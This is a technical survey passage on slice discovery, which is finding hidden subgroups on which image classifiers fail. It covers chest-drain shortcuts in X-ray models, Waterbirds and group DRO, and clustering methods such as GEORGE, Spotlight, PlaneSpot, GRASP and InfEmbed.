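# Finding hidden subgroups where a model fails, using learned representations

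## Hidden subgroups and the slice discovery problem

Slice discovery is the search for groups of examples on which a trained machine-learning model does badly, when nobody has labelled those groups beforehand. An image classifier can score well over a whole test set and still get most pictures of one kind wrong, because a small group has little effect on the average. If engineers know about the group, they can measure accuracy on it directly. If they don't, they can use a slice discovery method, which takes the model and a set of labelled examples and returns subsets, called slices, that may contain the weak group.

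The usual example of a hidden subgroup comes from radiology. A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and the team measured performance again using AUC, the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain in the picture,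 and 0.77 without one.

In about 80% of the collapsed lung cases in the test set, doctors had already treated the patient with a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on treated patients. The network did worse on untreated patients. They most needed a diagnosis, because a collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

Later studies also found this gap, but its size varied widely. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested how well eight large pretrained image models detected small collapsed lungs. With a simple classifier on top of each frozen model, two of them caught 97% and 96% of the cases with a chest tube in view, but all eight did no better than guessing on cases without one. Training the whole network further brought one model to 72% on the tube-free cases and another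 to 59%.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested a newer model, MedCLIP, on the X-ray collection from the 2019 study and found a much smaller gap (0.840 with drains, 0.812 without). That result is hard to interpret because, for X-rays without a collapsed lung, they relied on drain labels from another network, which labelled 46% of those test images as containing a drain. When they inspected five images by eye, three labelled drain-free contained one.

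In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), including Oakden-Rayner, report a clear counter-example. They tested a commercial classifier on 2,557 X-ray studies. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple collapsed lungs, and it did not do meaningfully worse in any subgroup they checked, including those based on chest drains. The weakness therefore depends on the model and its training, and a team cannot assume it is present or absent without checking.

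### Hidden stratification and how to measure it

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named the problem hidden stratification. It arises because labels are coarser than the things they describe. A "lung cancer" label covers solid and subsolid tumours, central and peripheral ones, and a model may perform very differently on these without the overall score showing it. They reported differences of up to 20% on clinically important groups, and the abstract of the full version under the same title (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives a relative difference of over 20%. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, lists hidden stratification among the main ways such systems fall short despite high headline scores.

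The 2019 study described three ways of measuring it. In schema completion, an expert writes a fuller list of subclasses in advance and labels the test data with them. A hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in a less common location. The method is thorough for the subclasses on the list, but it misses any the expert didn't think of, and new treatments can make the list out of date.

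Error auditing looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how the radiologist found the chest drains. It doesn't require a list of subgroups, but the auditor must be able to see the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors for anyone to notice.

In algorithmic measurement, a program searches for the subgroups, and slice discovery grew out of this approach. The program compares embeddings rather than raw pixels. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a network turns an input, and similar inputs tend to have embeddings that lie close together. A clustering algorithm then divides these embeddings, treated as points, into groups. The simplest, k-means, places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. A Gaussian mixture model instead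 treats the points as samples from several bell-shaped clouds, and fitting it means estimating each cloud's centre, spread and share of the data. It gives each point a probability of belonging to each cloud, whereas k-means assigns each point to a single group.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means on the network's own embedding of the test images, one class at a time, with k from 2 to 5. For each k, they considered only clusters of more than 100 images and took the two whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart. The method worked well on collapsed lungs, where 17% of the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% of the low-error cluster. It failed on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays. The two clusters had nearly the same share of images with metal hardware (29% and 26%) and degenerative joint disease (12% and 8%), although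 the model performed very differently on the hardware and joint disease groups. The team already knew what to look for, and they left open whether someone who had never thought about drains would have spotted the difference between the two clusters.

### Why some groups are weak

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, surveyed reported cases and sorted them under three causes: rarity, spurious cues and noisy labels.

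Rarity is the easiest to demonstrate because an experimenter can create it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small images in 20 broad classes with five subclasses each, using only the broad labels. Even with equal numbers of every subclass, accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30 points below accuracy on its class. Shuffling the subclass labels at random cut the variation between subclasses by 66% on average, so most of it was not due to chance. The researchers then removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins dropped from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole dropped only from 69% to 65%, which few people would investigate.

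Noisy labels have a similar effect. Giving a quarter of the mountain images a random wrong label lowered accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, while accuracy on the broad class fell only 5 points. The labels in MURA were already noisy because the original radiologists had marked only 60% of the degenerative joint disease cases as abnormal. A model trained on those labels had an AUC of 0.76 on that group and 0.91 overall.

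A spurious cue, such as the chest drain, is an input feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The model performs worse on the subgroup where the cue is missing or points to the wrong label.

In practice the causes combine, and rarity alone does not make a model perform poorly on a group. Images with metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal MURA cases, yet the model did better on them (0.98) than on any other group, presumably because metal stands out on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues listed subtle visual features as a fourth cause. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar cause, inherent hardness, in which some subclasses look so much like another class that even the best possible model would make errors on them. Finding such a group is still useful to a hospital, but retraining on it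 may not help much.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Much of the research uses an artificial example in which the groups are known. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land, so the background is a spurious cue. Bird and background together define four groups, with the counts that *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same data, gives:

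| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Background fits the bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | Yes |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | No |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | No |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | Yes |

Standard training (empirical risk minimisation) looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Averages are forgiving here. In data with the training set's proportions, a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and still reach 98.8% accuracy. Worst-group accuracy removes that cover. For a model $f$, inputs $x$, labels $y$ and groups $g$, it is

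$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \; P\big(f(x) = y \mid \text{group } g\big),$$

that is, the accuracy on whichever group has the lowest. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. (They weighted the average by the groups' shares of the training set, since the test set has far more of the rare combinations.)

Their remedy was group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation. It replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

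$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \text{average loss of model } \theta \text{ on group } g.$$

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss, so that examples from those groups change the model more. But a large network can fit every training image, including those from rare groups, which leaves little loss in any group for the algorithm to reduce. When this happened, group DRO reached only 76.9% accuracy on the worst test group. The team had to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a stronger penalty on large network weights or by ending training early. After tuning both methods, they got 93.5% accuracy on average and 91.4% on the worst group with group DRO, compared with 97.0% and 63.7% with standard training.

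That gain is large compared with the 3.5-point loss in average accuracy, but the method requires a group label for every training image. Someone has to know that backgrounds matter and record them, and nobody has that knowledge when the groups are hidden.

### The formal problem

Eyuboglu and colleagues gave the task a precise statement. Each example has an input $X$, a label $Y$ and, for each of $k$ true groups, a hidden marker $S^{(j)}$ equal to 1 if the example belongs to group $j$ and 0 if not. The model $h$ is weak on group $j$ if its performance $\ell$ (accuracy, for instance) is lower inside the group than outside it by more than a chosen margin $\varepsilon$:

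$$E\big[\ell(h(X),Y) \mid S^{(j)}=1\big] \;<\; E\big[\ell(h(X),Y) \mid S^{(j)}=0\big] - \varepsilon.$$

In their own experiments the margin was 10 points of accuracy. A slice discovery method then has

- as input, the trained model $h$ and a set of labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$, without the markers $S$;
- as output, a set of slicing functions $\psi^{(1)}, \psi^{(2)}, \dots$, each of which decides for any example whether it belongs to that slice.

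The method succeeds if, for every true group $u$, it finds a slice $v$ whose members mostly belong to $u$, meaning that $P(S^{(u)}=1 \mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1)$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$. For Waterbirds, the method would receive the classifier and the photographs with their bird labels, but no background labels. A good result would include a slice made up mostly of waterbirds on land.

A useful slice must have a high error rate and be coherent, meaning that its members share something a person can name. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone. Returning all the misclassified images gives a slice with 100% error but no coherence, while the model may do fine on a coherent slice such as all the photographs taken at night. The success criterion measures a slice's purity, not its coverage, so a slice with a handful of waterbirds on land can pass even if it leaves out most of that group.

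### Matching, weakness and change

Papers on slice discovery often run together three questions that need different evidence.

On Waterbirds, a researcher can check whether a slice matches a real group by comparing it with the recorded background of each image. A hospital's archive may have no such record, in which case somebody has to look at the images and decide what they have in common.

A match does not show that the model is truly weak on that group. Suppose a program divides a test set into fifty clusters and returns the one with the highest error rate. Some clusters, especially small ones, will have high error rates by chance, and choosing the worst cluster favours these. To check whether the weakness is real, one must collect fresh examples of the supposed group and measure the error rate again. The formal statement omits this step because it assumes that the model is weak on every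 true group.

If only the proportions of the groups change, a model's overall accuracy on the new data is the sum of $q_g a_g$ over the groups, where $a_g$ is its accuracy on group $g$ and $q_g$ is that group's share of the new data. This sum can never be lower than the smallest $a_g$, the worst-group accuracy. For example, the standard Waterbirds model could drop from 97.3% to 60.0% in a place where every bird belonged to its worst group, but no further. This limit is guaranteed only while the accuracy within each group stays the same. A new camera or an unfamiliar species can change $a_g$ itself, and may create a weak group that the old data did not contain. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that training, validation and test data all come from one distribution, so a method can meet their criterion without showing whether the model will fail on a group after the data change.

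Researchers disagree about where to search for hidden subgroups. Some methods, such as GEORGE by Sohoni and colleagues, cluster the model's own representation. Others, such as Domino, search an outside embedding that places images and text in the same space. Still others group failures by named concepts. More sceptical researchers argue that no method can find hidden groups without assumptions about what they look like.

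## The case for clustering the model's own representation

In a neural network that classifies images, all the layers but the last turn the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers also called features. The last layer computes a score for each class from those features alone, so two pictures with the same features get the same prediction, however different they look to a person. This is the best reason to look for groups where the model fails in its own embedding. Sohoni and colleagues based their 2020 method, GEORGE, on this fact.

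### Why a difference in accuracy must show in the features

If a model is more accurate on one group within a class than on another, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, the two groups' features must have different distributions, because identical distributions would give equal accuracy. Sohoni and colleagues add that a larger accuracy gap means a clearer separation, because the group with lower accuracy must lie further across the decision boundary, the surface in the embedding where the prediction switches from one class to the other.

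They illustrate this with two groups of equal size. The model is right on a share $a_1$ of the strong group and a smaller share $a_2$ of the weak one. Someone who knows nothing about the groups sorts the examples into those the model got right and those it got wrong. The weak group's share of the errors is then

$$\frac{1-a_2}{(1-a_1)+(1-a_2)}.$$

If two groups of equal size have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, the weak group supplies 80% of the errors and the strong group 60% of the correct answers. Guessing "weak" for every error and "strong" for every correct answer would put 65% of the examples in the right group, against 50% by chance. In general, this rule is right with probability $(1 + a_1 - a_2)/2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the accuracies of the strong and weak groups, so the accuracy gap sets a minimum for how well the features can separate them.

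Hidden groups are usually rare, though, and a rare group makes up a much smaller share of the errors. If the weak group is only 5% of its class and the accuracies stay the same, it accounts for about 17% of the errors. That is more than three times its share of the class, but five in six errors still come from the strong group.

The argument needs no assumption about what the groups look like, but it shows only that their features differ. Two groups can have different average features and still overlap in one smooth cloud, with no gap for a clustering algorithm to find. The argument also doesn't show that the errors are coherent. If the model is equally accurate on two groups in the available data, the argument gives no reason to expect their features to differ.

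### The generative model and the theorem

To show when clustering can recover the groups, Sohoni and colleagues assumed a particular way in which the data arise. Each example has $k$ hidden attributes $Z = (Z_1, \dots, Z_k)$, each equal to $-1$ or $+1$. In Waterbirds, one attribute is the type of bird and another is the background. Each combination of values is a group. The attributes give rise to a vector $V$ of $k$ underlying features, and fixed functions $g$ and $h$ produce the picture $X$ and the label $Y$:

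$$Z \;\to\; V, \qquad X = g(V), \qquad Y = h(Z).$$

Given the attributes, each feature $V_i$ is Gaussian and does not depend on attributes listed after $Z_i$. If $h$ ignores an attribute, groups that differ only in that attribute share a label and become hidden subgroups. The Gaussian assumption makes each group a single cloud of points rather than an arbitrary subset of the data.

Standard training can fail in this model even when the groups are easy to tell apart. Sohoni and colleagues give an example with two features. The positive class has a common group centred at $(4, 4)$ and a rare one at $(-4, 2)$, and the negative class has a common group at $(-4, -4)$ and a rare one at $(4, -2)$. As the rare groups' share of the data shrinks towards zero, and the spread within each group shrinks with it, a linear classifier under standard training converges to the boundary $v_1 + v_2 = 0$, which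 suits the common groups best. The coordinates of the rare positive group's centre sum to $-2$, so that group falls on the wrong side and accuracy on it approaches zero. Group DRO converges to $-v_1 + 4v_2 = 0$, which puts all four centres on the correct side at equal distances, and its worst-group accuracy approaches 100%. The two positive centres are more than eight units apart, so a clustering algorithm could easily have supplied the group labels that group DRO needs.

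The theorem extends this to a general guarantee. Let $R(f)$ be the average loss of a model $f$ on its worst group, $n$ the number of training examples, and $\hat f$ the model that minimises the worst-group loss when an algorithm has estimated the groups from the data. With high probability,

$$R(\hat f) - \min_{f} R(f) \;\le\; \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

In words, the extra loss from not knowing the groups shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Training with the true group labels gives the same rate. The proof relies on these conditions:

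- Each group has its own distinct Gaussian distribution, in a feature space that the algorithm can use. In the generative model, this means recovering $V$ from the picture.
- The loss and the model are Lipschitz (a small change in their inputs can change their outputs only by a proportionate amount), the model's parameters are bounded, and so is the loss.
- A specific algorithm for learning Gaussian mixtures estimates the groups, and it receives the correct number of them.
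- Each example counts towards every group $c$ in its class, with weight $p(x \mid c)/p(x \mid \text{class})$, so that examples typical of a group count most towards its loss.

In the image experiments, GEORGE departs from several of these conditions. It uses the network's features in place of $V$ and estimates the number of groups. It also assigns each example to a single cluster, because this worked better than weighted membership in early trials. The theorem therefore shows what clustering could achieve with ideal features, but guarantees nothing about real photographs. Real features vary in quality. When Sohoni and colleagues trained two small networks on handwritten digits, the individual digits formed clear clusters in the convolutional network's features but overlapped much more in those of a simpler, fully connected network.

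### GEORGE step by step

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Train a model on the class labels with standard training.
2. Pass the training images through it and record the features from the penultimate layer, the one just before the output.
3. Reduce the features to one or two numbers per image. One option is UMAP, an algorithm that maps points from many dimensions to a few while keeping near neighbours close together. The other is the "loss component", an image's position along the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary.
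4. Fit Gaussian mixtures to each class separately, with between 2 and 10 clusters, and keep the number that gives the highest silhouette score.
5. Split each cluster into five and keep only the pieces that pass a quality check (over-clustering).
6. Give the cluster labels to group DRO as if they were true group labels, and train a new model.

The silhouette score measures how well a point fits its cluster. If $a$ is the point's average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, the score is

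$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

A point's silhouette score is close to 1 if the point is deep inside a well-separated cluster, around 0 if it is between two clusters, and negative if it is nearer to another cluster than to its own. GEORGE averages these scores and needs no group labels to do so.

K-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and rare groups on which the model does poorly tend to be in small clusters. GEORGE addresses this by over-clustering, which splits the clusters further. Simply asking for more clusters would create spurious ones with erratic accuracies, so GEORGE keeps a piece as a new cluster only if it exceeds a minimum size and its points have a higher silhouette score than before the split.

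The silhouette score is higher for compact clusters, whether or not they match real groups. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, blond men are a rare group on which classifiers trained to recognise blond hair do poorly. Clusters from an outside image model matched this group far better than clusters from the classifier's own features, but their silhouette score was lower, so GEORGE's automatic selection would have chosen the classifier's features.

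The choice in step 3 affects how much the benchmark results show about clustering. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the team used only the loss component. They acknowledge that this comes close to picking out the images the network got wrong or nearly wrong, and call it "a crude but effective heuristic". Results on those two datasets support the separability argument but are weak evidence that the rest of the embedding reveals hidden groups. For the other two datasets, handwritten digits and skin lesions, the team used two-dimensional UMAP features, which test that idea more directly.

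### How closely the worst cluster tracks the worst group

The first five steps already give an estimate of worst-group accuracy: measure the accuracy on each cluster and take the lowest. Sohoni and colleagues compared this estimate with the true figure on all four datasets. In the digit task, the model separates digits below five from the rest, after the team removed 95% of the 8s from the training data. In the skin lesion task, it separates benign from malignant lesions, and about half the benign pictures contain a coloured patch that makes them easy to classify. The results for models with standard training were:

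| Dataset | Overall | Worst cluster | Worst known group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Digits | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Skin lesions (AUC) | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.922 without a patch; 0.875 if biopsied |

On average, the worst cluster's score was less than half as far from the true worst-group score as the overall score was. A team with only the Waterbirds clusters would learn that the model has a serious weakness despite its 97.3% overall accuracy, but would still overestimate accuracy on the weakest group by 13.5 points. On CelebA, the overestimate was 16.4 points. Both overestimates occur because the clusters mix the weak group with easier images. One Waterbirds cluster contained about 90% of the waterbirds on land, but these images made up only about a fifth of the cluster.

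On the digits, the estimate was too low because GEORGE often isolated a small cluster of 7s written with a bar through the stem, on which accuracy was below 90%. The benchmark had no label for this group, so the cluster may be a better guide to the model's weakness than the "true" figure.

Similarly, in 70% of runs on the skin lesion images, GEORGE divided the benign pictures without a patch into separate clusters. In one cluster, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. Using the image records, the researchers measured the model on biopsied lesions and found that it did worse there (0.875) than on patch-free images as a whole (0.922). This is the strongest result for GEORGE as a way of finding groups, because the clusters pointed to a weakness that the original labels did not cover.

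The size of the estimation error is hard to predict. In models retrained with group DRO, the worst cluster's accuracy overstated that of the worst real group by 2 points on Waterbirds (78.3% against 76.2%) but by 17 points on CelebA (70.8% against 53.7%). A large gap between the overall score and the worst cluster's accuracy is therefore a useful warning, but the latter can't be read as the accuracy of a real group.

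*Beyond Metadata* (2026), a study of hidden subgroups in medical imaging, lists GEORGE among current approaches and warns that the groups such methods find may mean little to a clinician.

### Searching for regions of high loss

GEORGE divides every class into clusters, most of which the model handles well. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, searched directly for regions of the embedding where the average loss is high. Their method places a soft-edged ball, the spotlight, among the points. An example with features $x_i$ gets the weight

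$$w_i = \max\big(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the spotlight's centre and $\tau$ controls how narrow it is. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, the method solves

$$\max_{\mu,\tau} \; \frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i}{\sum_i w_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \ge S.$$

Without the minimum size $S$, the spotlight could shrink to the single worst example. The team set $S$ to 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data, after finding that smaller spotlights had no visible theme and larger ones mixed too many things. The spotlight starts by covering the whole dataset and gradually narrows. To find another weak region, the method multiplies each loss by $1 - w_i/\max_j w_j$, which removes most of the loss already covered, and then searches again.

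A test on Amazon reviews shows why it helps to search for regions of high loss and not just individual high-loss examples. The reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabelled, such as angry reviews with four or five stars. One spotlight instead found reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because its training data were in English. Spanish reviews lie close together in the embedding, whereas labelling mistakes can occur anywhere.

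Unlike GEORGE's clusters, spotlights can also span several classes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one spotlight contained many kinds of tools that the model confused with each other. On a collection of faces, d'Eon and colleagues found separate spotlights on side views, young children and shadowed faces, while the images in GEORGE's worst clusters had little in common beyond their label. However, they judged these themes largely by looking at examples, and they describe their chest X-ray results as more ambiguous.

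### Clustering a flat map of the embedding

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, returned to clustering but simplified the space first. Their method, PlaneSpot, takes all the images of one class and reduces their features to two dimensions with scvis, a tool that biologists developed to pick out cell types, including rare ones, in high-dimensional data. It then adds the model's confidence as a third coordinate:

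$$r_i = \big(s_{i1},\; s_{i2},\; \gamma h_i\big).$$

Here $s_{i1}$ and $s_{i2}$ are the image's coordinates on the two-dimensional map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $h_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how much confidence counts relative to position. A larger $\gamma$ keeps confident and unconfident predictions further apart, even if the images have similar representations.

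PlaneSpot fits a Gaussian mixture to these points and chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. For a cluster of $m$ images with $e$ errors, that is

$$\text{rank score} = \frac{e}{m} \times e = \frac{e^2}{m}.$$

A cluster of 4 images that are all wrong scores 4, while a cluster of 100 images with 40 errors scores 16 and ranks first. Ranking by error rate alone would put the 4-image cluster first, although a rate based on so few examples may be due to chance.

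A two-dimensional embedding is easy to plot, so a person can look for groups directly. When Plumb and colleagues examined such plots for several large datasets, they could see weak groups known from earlier work, so the model's features did contain information about these groups, as the separability argument predicts. But many of the groups appeared as small or oddly shaped patches that a standard clustering algorithm would probably miss. In their tests on artificial images, performance also depended less on which visual attribute defined the weak group when methods used the model's own features instead of another model's.

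### Clustering the gradients of the loss

The features describe what the network computed from an image, but not whether its answer was right. PlaneSpot adds this information as an extra coordinate. GRASP, a method that Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, developed, builds it into every coordinate. It represents each example by the gradient of its loss,

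$$f_i = \frac{\partial\, \ell(y_i, h_\theta(x_i))}{\partial \theta},$$

which gives the direction in which the model's parameters $\theta$ would have to move for the loss on that example to change fastest. For logistic regression, a simple classifier with weights $w$ and bias $b$ that outputs a probability $\sigma(w^\top x + b)$, the gradient is

$$f = \big(\sigma(w^\top x + b) - y\big)\begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

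that is, the error multiplied by the input. If the model is confidently right, the error is near 0 and the point shrinks towards the origin. If it is confidently wrong, the error is near $1$ or $-1$ and the point keeps almost its full length. The correctly classified examples therefore gather in one place, and the misclassified ones stay spread out according to their features.

This solves a problem with clustering ordinary features, which Zeng and colleagues illustrate with artificial data. A large group may consist of several clumps, one of which lies close to the small group. Clustering the features could easily merge that clump with the small group. In gradient space, the well-classified clumps lie close together, away from the small group.

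GRASP then applies DBSCAN to each class. This algorithm forms clusters where points are densely packed and treats isolated points as outliers, so it doesn't need to know the number of groups. The distance between two examples is

$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{(f_i - \bar f)\cdot(f_j - \bar f)}{\lVert f_i - \bar f\rVert\, \lVert f_j - \bar f\rVert},$$

where $\bar f$ is the average gradient in the class. It is small when two gradients point the same way from the average. In the feature space, the large group dominates the average, but misclassified examples have the longest gradients and pull $\bar f$ towards the small group, so it ends up between the two.

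Outliers matter because a mislabelled image and an image from a rare group can both have a high loss, but a team would want to discard the mislabelled image and give more weight to the rare one. DBSCAN can separate them if the rare group forms a dense patch and the mislabelled images do not. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient representation erases differences among examples the model gets right, so it can't reveal subgroups inside a group that the model handles well.

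### Clustering by the influence of training examples

In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) wanted the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason". A hip-fracture model used at a new hospital might fail on some X-rays because it relied on a trace of the old hospital's scanner, and on others because they show kinds of patients missing from its training data. These errors need different repairs, so Wang and colleagues wanted them in different slices.

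They define the reason for a prediction through the training examples that shaped it. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test example $z$ would change if the team removed a training example $z'$ and trained the model again:

$$I(z', z) = \nabla_\theta L(z')^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Both gradients are the kind GRASP uses. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Computing $I(z', z)$ for every training example gives a long list of numbers for each test example. Test examples with similar lists depend on the training data in similar ways.

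Such lists have as many entries as there are training examples, which makes them awkward to cluster. The team's method, InfEmbed, approximates the inverse Hessian by $M \Lambda^{-1} M^\top$, where $M$ has only a small number of columns and $\Lambda$ is diagonal, and gives each example a much shorter "influence embedding":

$$\mu(z) = \Lambda^{-1/2} M^\top \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The dot product $\mu(z')^\top \mu(z)$ equals the approximate influence of $z'$ on $z$. Wang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the squared distance between two examples' influence embeddings is an upper limit on the squared distance between their full lists of influences. Examples with close embeddings therefore have similar influences from the whole training set. InfEmbed runs k-means on the influence embeddings of the test examples. A variant keeps splitting clusters until it finds slices below a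 chosen accuracy and above a chosen size, so the user doesn't have to pick the number of clusters.

A simplified case connects this method with GEORGE. If one considers only the last layer and leaves out the rescaling by the Hessian, the similarity between two examples is

$$(y-p)^\top(y'-p') \;\times\; x^\top x',$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are their last-layer features, $y$ and $y'$ their true labels written as vectors, and $p$ and $p'$ the model's predicted probabilities. The second factor is similarity in the embedding. The first is large when the model makes large errors of the same kind on both examples. InfEmbed therefore needs no separate setting like PlaneSpot's $\gamma$ to balance features against errors, because the balance follows from the loss.

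The model's predictions on two images may share a cause in this sense, because they depend on the same training examples, even when the images don't look alike to anyone. An InfEmbed slice can therefore meet the paper's definition of coherence and still be hard to describe.

Recent work still combines what an input is like with how the model behaves on it. *AIA²* (2026), a method for language models that label names and other entities in text, clusters a semantic embedding together with the model's loss, uncertainty and margin. Its rationale is that clustering inputs alone leaves out the model's behaviour, while clustering predictions alone groups unrelated texts together. It repeats the clustering during training, so the slices change with the model.

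### Memorised training examples

The separability argument depends on a gap in accuracy, but a network that fits every training image has no such gap on its training data. It classifies even the training photographs of waterbirds on land correctly, and it may have done so by memorising details of those particular photographs. If so, new photographs of waterbirds on land could have quite different features, and a cluster found in the training data would not capture them.

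There is good evidence that networks partly memorise rare groups. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared accuracy on training and test images in Waterbirds. The difference was less than 1.5 points for the two common groups, but accuracy fell from 47.8% in training to 35.7% in testing for landbirds on water, and from 69.6% to 57.0% for waterbirds on land. They then switched off the two or three channels with the largest gradients for each group. This changed training accuracy by up to 12 points on the rare groups but by at most 2.2 points on the common ones, while test accuracy on the rare groups stayed fairly stable. *FairDropout* (2025) describes a similar pattern for blond men in a face dataset, where switching off the neurons most critical to a memorised example improved test accuracy on the worst group in about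 three quarters of cases.

These experiments measure accuracy and do not show where the features lie, but work on rare classes gives some evidence. *Dual Compensation Residual Networks for Class Imbalanced Learning* (2023) compared the average features of each class in training and test data, and found that test images from rare classes drift towards similar common classes. *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2022) attributes a similar gap between training and test features to the small number of varied examples available for rare classes. A hidden group inside a class is a slightly different case, but the same drift probably happens there at least sometimes.

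An extreme form of the objection comes from neural collapse, in which long training draws the last-layer features of a class's training examples towards a single point. A complete collapse would leave nothing to cluster. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs such as "airplane or dog". They trained a network on the five labels until its features appeared to have collapsed, but the small variation that remained still separated the original classes. They then clustered each pair into two and trained a linear classifier on the resulting labels. The classifier reached 93% accuracy on the original ten classes in the test set, close to what the same network achieves with ordinary labels.

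This result also shows that features can separate groups even when the model is equally accurate on them, which goes beyond the argument behind GEORGE. But the merged classes were equally large and often looked very different, so separating them is easier than separating out a rare group that differs only in its background. Full collapse may also be uncommon in practice. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, measured collapse on four standard group benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that it did not seem to occur within the usual length of training.

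Memorisation is the more serious worry, and the usual answer is to search held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. The model can't have memorised these examples, so its errors and features on them resemble those it will produce on new data from the same source. Plumb and colleagues used held-out test images for this reason. Spotlight searches validation data, and InfEmbed clusters test examples.

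Retraining experiments offer only weak evidence that training and test features differ. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that refitting only a network's last layer improved performance on rare groups much more with held-out data than with reused training data. But Hill and colleagues traced most of the benefit of such retraining to a better balance of groups in the held-out set.

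GEORGE and GRASP cluster the training set because they need group labels for the examples they will retrain on. On Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE leaves less room for memorisation by taking its features from a model with a strong penalty on large weights, and it reports that this improved the clusters. For Waterbirds, GRASP computes gradients from a logistic regression on the fixed features of a pretrained network, so there are far fewer parameters to fit than in the full network.

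When a group is rare, a held-out set may contain too few examples of it for a spotlight to isolate. A random fifth of the Waterbirds training set would be 959 images, of which only about 11 would show waterbirds on land. At the 2% setting, a spotlight must have a total weight of at least 19, and no image can contribute more than 1, so it would have to include images from outside this group. Holding out more data would help the search but leave the model even fewer examples of the group to learn from.

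## The case for searching an outside image-text embedding

Because a classifier may memorise its rare training examples, its own embedding can be a poor place to search for a group such as waterbirds on land. A network trained on other data is unlikely to embed the classifier's 56 training photographs of that group differently from new ones. If it represents backgrounds, all photographs of waterbirds on land should lie close together in its embedding. For this reason, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) chose an outside embedding for their method in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*.

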